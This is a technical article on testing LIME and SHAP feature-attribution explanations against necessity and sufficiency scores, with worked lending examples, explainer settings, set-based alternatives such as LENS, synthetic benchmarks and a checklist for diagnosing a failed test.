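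One class can also dominate the standard background without the user intending it. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit applicant's prediction against all applicants, only those who repaid, and only those who defaulted. The explanation against all applicants looked more like the one against those who repaid, because more applicants had repaid than defaulted. With such data, standard SHAP effectively compares people predicted to default with the opposite class and people predicted to repay with their own. Researchers should therefore report test results separately for each class.

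The choice of background rows can affect the ranking even when they all come from the right population. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions with different random sets of 100 background rows. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, but on two small datasets the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

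Summarising the background with cluster averages made the rankings more stable but moved them away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, 89% of these explanations had a top three that differed from the full-data version by more than Hwang and colleagues' threshold, compared with 6% for backgrounds of randomly chosen rows. A stable SHAP ranking can therefore consistently differ from the one the user intended to compute.

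### What to change in LIME and SHAP

Users can change the neighbourhood without modifying either explainer's code. The documentation for SHAP and LIME lists the relevant settings.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP: `data` | Supplied by the user | Background rows |
| SHAP: `l1_reg` | Ten features | How many features Kernel SHAP selects |
| LIME: `sample_around_instance` | Off | Whether draws centre on the input or on the training average |
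| LIME: `kernel_width` | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | How quickly a sample's weight falls with distance |
| LIME: `discretize_continuous` | On | Whether LIME sorts continuous features into quartiles |

For SHAP, the most useful change is to pass `data` a set of rows that the classifier puts in the other class, preferably ones close to the input. Predicted labels rather than true ones should determine the class, since the test is about the classifier's decisions. This background suits questions about what would reverse a decision. The standard background is better for showing how a patient differs from the average patient, even if it scores worse on necessity.

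SHAP's standard tool for masking tabular features keeps at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit. More rows take longer to process, but a few runs with different rows will show whether the top features are stable. Kernel SHAP's limit of ten features would leave at least 14 tied at zero on data with 24 features, so a researcher who wants to compare full rankings should raise it to 24.

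For LIME, turning on `sample_around_instance` moves the draws closer to the input. The user should also turn off `discretize_continuous`, because when it is on, LIME samples quartiles without centring the draws on the input. A smaller kernel width makes the explanation more local but gives fewer samples much weight, so the coefficients become noisier unless the user draws more than the default 5,000 samples. To use balanced samples, as Pawar and colleagues recommend, the user can supply their own rows, predictions and distances to LIME's underlying `LimeBase` class. Their results suggest that changing the class mix will make little difference for a linear classifier.

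Researchers should choose these settings before looking at the necessity and sufficiency scores. Pawar and colleagues also tested DiCE, trying several numbers of counterfactuals and choosing 200 because it gave the best correlation with the scores. Anyone who tunes an explainer this way needs to test it on separate data points. *Optimal Neighborhood Contexts in Explainable AI* (Pawar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2024) instead evaluates neighbourhoods by how well the explanations show a user whether the information collected so far is enough for a classification, and which feature to collect next.

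## What a pass or a failure shows about the explanation

A failed test counts against an explanation only if important features should be both necessary and sufficient. Chowdhury and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and don't derive it from how LIME or SHAP works. It holds for simple additive models, but with other classifiers a correct explanation can fail the test, and sometimes no ranking could pass.

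### A correct SHAP explanation that fails

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has valid ID and either a guarantor or collateral:

f = x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)

Here x₁ is 1 if an applicant has a guarantor, x₂ is 1 if they have collateral and x₃ is 1 if they have valid ID. Each is otherwise 0. Among applicants, 10% have a guarantor, 10% have collateral and 95% have valid ID, and the three features are independent. We want to explain why an applicant with all three was approved.

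| Feature | SHAP value | Necessity | Forward sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.39 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Collateral | 0.39 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Valid ID | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |

This applicant has both a guarantor and collateral, so losing either one would not change the decision, but losing the ID would lead to a refusal. The ID therefore ranks first on necessity, but it ranks last on sufficiency. Of the declined applicants, 94% have valid ID but neither a guarantor nor collateral, so giving them a guarantor would get them approved. Only 1% are missing just the ID and would be approved if they had it.

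The SHAP values are computed exactly, yet their rank correlation (tau-b) is −1 with the necessity scores and +1 with the sufficiency scores. Even though SHAP and sufficiency rank the features in the same order, their proportions differ. The guarantor's SHAP value is 11 times the ID's, but its sufficiency score is 81 times the ID's.

SHAP gives little credit to a condition that almost everyone meets, because it fills in an unknown feature from the population. If we reveal the guarantor first, the expected approval rate rises from 0.18 to 0.95. Revealing the ID last raises it only to 1, because nearly everyone has an ID. The necessity score instead sets the ID to its only other value and counts the resulting refusal in full, however rare that value is.

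If only half of applicants had valid ID, the SHAP values would be 0.27 for the guarantor, 0.27 for collateral and 0.37 for the ID. The necessity scores would stay the same, and the sufficiency scores would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. SHAP would now pass on necessity and fail on sufficiency. The switch happens when about 60% of applicants have valid ID. In both populations, necessity and sufficiency rank the features in opposite orders, so no ranking can satisfy both.

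LIME's ranking for this applicant depends on the width of its neighbourhood. If LIME draws altered values at their population frequencies and weights every altered row equally, the coefficients are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.19, which matches the sufficiency order. As the neighbourhood narrows, rows that differ from the applicant in a single feature dominate the fit, and the coefficients approach the necessity scores of 0, 0 and 1.

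A wrong explanation can also pass. If a bug made a SHAP program return 0, 0 and 1 for this applicant, the resulting ranking would match the necessity scores perfectly, even though the correct SHAP values fail the test.

### Where the premise holds

Suppose a model's output is a sum with one term per feature:

output = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_M(x_M)

As with the linear and naive Bayes models, the SHAP value of feature j is then gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(xⱼ)]. Replacing this row's value of the feature with background values changes the output by an average of this size, and so does putting this row's value into background rows. If the necessity and sufficiency scores measured the average change in output, with replacement values from SHAP's background, both would equal the feature's importance and the premise would hold exactly.

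Interactions between features break this equality. So does counting changed decisions, since a decision is not a sum even when the underlying output is.

### Redundant features

The guarantor and the collateral had zero necessity because each was a backup for the other, like the duplicate education columns in the census data. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* isolates this effect by comparing decision rules that give the same SHAP values. In the simplest version, two features both equal 1, and one rule requires both (AND) while the other requires at least one (OR). The SHAP values below use a background of zeros, and the sufficiency scores treat all four combinations of values as equally likely.

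| Rule | SHAP value of each feature | Necessity of each | Forward sufficiency of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody could use the SHAP values to tell the two rules apart, as with the two lending policies for Loan 4. The values are correct, because the two features share the credit equally under both rules, but one number per feature can't also show how the features combine.

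The paper's third example is more extreme. Three features all equal 1, and the decision is positive if

A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ ≥ 1

Setting any one feature to 0 reverses the decision, so all three have a necessity of 1. But their SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The features can be added in six orders. Adding A₃ changes the decision from negative to positive in two of them and from positive to negative in two others, so its contributions cancel and its SHAP value is 0. Exact cancellation is probably rare in trained classifiers, but partial cancellation could still lower a necessary feature's rank.

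Changing features together is an easy way to detect redundancy. If single features in a real dataset have necessity scores near zero but changing pairs of them often reverses decisions, the low scores are a poor reason to reject the ranking.

### Changed labels and changed probabilities

The mismatch between explaining a probability and counting changed labels can reverse a ranking even in an additive model.

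Suppose an applicant has a 0.95 probability of approval, and the lender requires at least 0.5. Any other type of job would lower the probability by 0.40, to 0.55. Half of the alternative payment records would lower it by 0.50, to 0.45, and the other half would make no difference. The effects are additive, and SHAP's background data contains only these alternatives.

| Feature | SHAP value for the probability | Average fall in probability | SHAP value for the decision | Necessity |
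|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment record | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The standard explanation ranks the job first but fails the necessity test because no change of job takes the applicant below the threshold. A researcher can remove the mismatch by scoring the average fall in probability instead of the share of changed labels, or by having SHAP explain the decision, coded as 0 or 1. Either change gives perfect agreement here. Explaining the decision does not always work, though, since the OR rule is already a decision and its features still have zero necessity.

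Attributions can also change a great deal even when the predicted labels stay the same. When Patel changed how the data represented age, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the condition, but most people's SHAP attributions changed materially. A score based on labels would miss most of the change in the model's probabilities.

### Is it fair to expect both properties?

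The best argument for the premise comes from how people read feature rankings rather than from the mathematics. People who see that income was the most important reason for a refusal tend to conclude that a higher income would have changed the outcome. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) concludes from a user study that feature-relevance explanations lead people to believe, wrongly, that they know enough to change a feature and get the result they want. Developers have a similar problem. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, without a standard way to turn Shapley values into statements about a model, "developers rely on their own mental model of what the values represent".

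If people read a ranking as a list of what would change the decision, a necessity test checks whether that reading is safe. If a bank shows SHAP rankings to declined applicants and the rankings fail the test, the bank can't excuse the failure by saying the values are mathematically correct.

The objection to testing LIME and SHAP this way is that they were never meant to measure necessity or sufficiency. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* criticizes the use of such feature weights to explain decisions, but accepts that the weights have a different purpose. On this view, a low necessity score doesn't show that an explanation failed at what it was designed to do.

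Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give this argument some mathematical support in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that, like SHAP, are complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline) and linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions). They prove that for moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This rules out a general guarantee that a high SHAP value implies a particular response to a change, but it doesn't mean that SHAP is usually uninformative.

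They advise defining the task and then, where possible, querying the model directly. The forward scores already come from such queries. For someone who wants to know which single change would reverse a decision, the necessity scores explain the decision better than any ranking they might be used to test.

Necessity may not be the right measure for every reader. The 2021 user study also suggests that counterfactual explanations can leave people worse at predicting the algorithm's output than no explanation, possibly because they draw attention to a few features people can change. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, therefore judge explanations separately for each use. They train a second model to do the user's task from the same information the user would see. Example tasks are predicting the classifier's output and predicting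 whether it would rise if a given feature increased. When two explanations differed significantly in how much they helped this model, people showed a similar difference.

The argument about readers is stronger when someone will act on the explanation, and the argument about purpose is stronger when a researcher wants to know whether LIME or SHAP works correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues want to select the most trustworthy explainer, which involves both concerns, and one test result can't settle both.

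### Scoring sets of features

Some researchers avoid the problem of ranking single features by looking for sets that are necessary or sufficient together.

#### LENS

Watson and colleagues call their method LENS, for "local explanations via necessity and sufficiency". The user chooses a classifier, a distribution of rows, a list of candidate conditions and an order of preference among them, such as shorter before longer. A condition might be "has a guarantor and valid ID". LENS then proceeds as follows:

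1. Estimate each condition's sufficiency, P(decision | condition), from sampled rows.
2. Keep the conditions whose sufficiency reaches a threshold τ, unless a preferred condition (for example, a subset) also reaches it.
3. Report the cumulative necessity of the list, which is the share of rows with the decision that meet at least one of its conditions.

For the lending rule, when 95% of applicants have valid ID, a threshold of 0.9 gives two minimal sets, the guarantor alone and the collateral alone. Each is enough for approval 95% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.99 gives "guarantor and ID" and "collateral and ID". Every approved applicant has at least one of these pairs, so their cumulative necessity is 100%. Together, the pairs show that approval requires valid ID and either a guarantor or collateral, which no ranking of the three features could convey.

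Watson and colleagues compared SHAP's top one to nine features with the best LENS set of the same size, on 50 German Credit applicants and 25 emails. The LENS sets were more sufficient at every size. The comparison was bound to favour LENS, because LENS searches for sufficiency directly, but it confirms that SHAP's top features are often not the most sufficient group.

Comparing LENS with Anchors, which searches for a sufficient if-then rule, is fairer because both methods had the same goal. In a test on 100 German Credit applicants with a target of 90% sufficiency, Anchors missed the target in 14% of cases at its default settings, and LENS never missed it.

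The main computational difficulty with LENS is the number of feature subsets, which grows from 256 for eight features to about 34 billion for the 35 features of the drilling data. Watson and colleagues recommend grouping low-level features into a few meaningful ones, as they did when they treated an email as a sender, a subject line and a few other parts. They see this limit on the number of features as partly a benefit, since few people could use an explanation that lists dozens of causes.

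#### A scale from necessity to sufficiency

Bharti and colleagues measure predictions instead of decisions. Let f_S(x) be the average prediction when the features in set S keep their values and the rest vary, and let f_∅(x) be the average when everything varies. They define two gaps:

- **Sufficiency gap:** |f(x) − f_S(x)|. This is small if the set alone nearly reproduces the prediction.
- **Necessity gap:** |f_R(x) − f_∅(x)|, where R is every feature outside S. This is small if the remaining features predict no better than the baseline.

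They then look for a set of limited size that minimises a weighted sum:

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

Setting α to 1 tests only sufficiency, and setting it to 0 tests only necessity. If the minimum is ε for some α between 0 and 1, the set's sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and its necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α).

The gaps for the lending rule are:

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
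|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Valid ID | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Guarantor and collateral | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Guarantor and ID | 0 | 0.77 |

With at most two features and equal weights, the best set is the guarantor and the collateral. The ID enters only if α is above 0.94. LENS, with its strict threshold, put the ID in every set. The two methods disagree because they define necessity differently. Bharti and colleagues check whether the prediction falls back to the average, and an applicant whose ID is unknown still has a 95% chance of approval, far above the average of 18%. Working with sets therefore solves redundancy, but the researcher still has to choose a definition of necessity.

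Bharti and colleagues also connect their measure to Shapley values. They treat the chosen set and the remaining features as two players, with the payoff for each group being minus its sufficiency gap. With α = ½, they prove that the set's Shapley value is at least

|f(x) − f_∅(x)| − (minimised sum)

For the guarantor and the collateral, the bound is 0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79, and the Shapley value is also 0.79. Searching for a set that is both necessary and sufficient therefore raises the set's Shapley value as a group, but it gives no information about how the features rank within the set.

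Bharti and colleagues trained a random forest on ten features to predict whether Californians earned over $50,000, then found the best feature sets for 100 people as they varied α, the weight on sufficiency. When sets were limited to three features, they moved steadily further from the purely necessary ones as α rose. When the limit was six, they changed sharply as soon as sufficiency had any weight and more slowly after that. If the best set for one person depends this much on α, it is unreasonable to expect one ranking to do well on both necessity and sufficiency.

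### Data with known attributions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange explanation may come from a faulty explainer or from a faulty model that the explainer describes correctly. A necessity test can also fail because the test and the explainer define importance differently. Synthetic data can help separate these causes because the researcher knows the true function.

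Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three tabular tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the outcome, and trained a neural network on 4,000 rows for each task. A feature's true attribution is its value (relative to the mean) multiplied by the slope of the function that generated the data.

| Task | Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.70 | 0.64 |
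| Linear | Attribution given to irrelevant features | 17% | 16% |
| Sparse, non-linear | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Sparse, non-linear | Attribution given to irrelevant features | 62% | 41% |
| Interactions | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Interactions | Attribution given to irrelevant features | 63% | 50% |

LIME did well when the function was linear and poorly when features interacted. In the interaction task, 14 of the 20 features were irrelevant, and LIME gave them 63% of the attribution. That is not much better than the 70% they would have received from an even spread across all 20.

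The figures for irrelevant features don't prove that the explanations are bad. A feature with no effect should get zero under any sensible definition, but the network may have used these features. It classified every training row correctly but only about 85% of the test rows in the two non-linear tasks, so it had memorised some noise. Katakam left out misclassified rows, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

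Another benchmark result suggests that the network differs greatly from the true function. Katakam tested a method that multiplies each feature's value by the network's slope for that feature. This is the formula used to compute the true attributions, applied to the network instead of the true function. The method's rank correlations were only 0.40 to 0.52, below SHAP's in all three tasks. A low score on this benchmark can therefore come from the network as well as from the explainer.

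In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) calculate the true importance of each feature from the trained network. Their tabular task has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, LIME scored 0.56, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and the plain gradient 0.98.

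The gradient's near-perfect score is expected because a gradient is, almost by definition, the effect of a tiny step. SHAP compared each feature with a baseline of zero, which may be a hundred steps away. Sampling error is unlikely to explain SHAP's low score, because three features have only eight subsets and the program drew 25 samples. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how much SHAP's definition of importance differs from the effect of a one-step change.

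Neither benchmark fully separates a bad explanation from a mismatch of definitions. A cleaner design first compares the explainer's output with the exact values it is supposed to estimate, which shows whether the explanation is correct. It then compares those exact values with the necessity and sufficiency scores, which shows whether the definitions agree. For the lending rule, we could make both comparisons by hand.

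This check doesn't always require synthetic data. The Adult-Income and LendingClub versions that Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues used have eight features, which form 256 subsets. With 100 background rows, computing exact SHAP values for one person takes at most 25,600 predictions, so a researcher could quickly check dozens of real explanations.

### The argument for firmer foundations

The lack of an agreed definition is a wider problem in explanation research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has built methods before deciding what they are for, and should now prioritize definitions and evaluation. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included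 a user study. The model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Almost a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

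Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has no clear measure of progress, whereas deep learning had the accuracy of its predictions. They are answering the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. A review by Dembinsky and colleagues supports their claim about explanation research. They found 362 publications with relevant metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups, but no consensus on which metrics to use.

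Necessity and sufficiency are unusual in having too many formal definitions. Another would not help much unless researchers also said which decision or action it was meant to support. That part of Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument applies directly to this test.

### Diagnosing a failed test

A researcher whose LIME or SHAP ranking fails can work through the possible causes in order, starting with the cheapest to check.

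1. Rerun the explainer on the same rows with new random seeds. If the ranks behind the failure keep swapping, draw more samples and repeat the test. Patel used reruns as a control and found that the change in SHAP's attribution for age exceeded its sampling noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two.
2. Match the test to the explainer. Use local scores, signed attributions and replacement values from the explainer's own background. Then either explain the decision or score the average change in probability.
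3. Change the top features in pairs and threes. If they reverse many decisions together but few alone, redundancy is the likely cause.
4. For a sample of rows, compute what the explainer is trying to estimate. For SHAP, this means exact values, or a very large sample if there are too many subsets. For LIME, it means the same fit with far more altered rows, plus a check that the line follows the classifier's output close to the original row.
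5. If the explainer's ranking differs from the result of step 4, or LIME's line fits badly, the explanation is bad. If neither is true, the explanation is correct and the definitions disagree.
6. When the definitions disagree, choose the one that suits the reader. Someone who wants to reverse a decision needs the necessity scores or a minimal set of changes, while someone who wants to know how a prediction differs from the average can keep the SHAP values.
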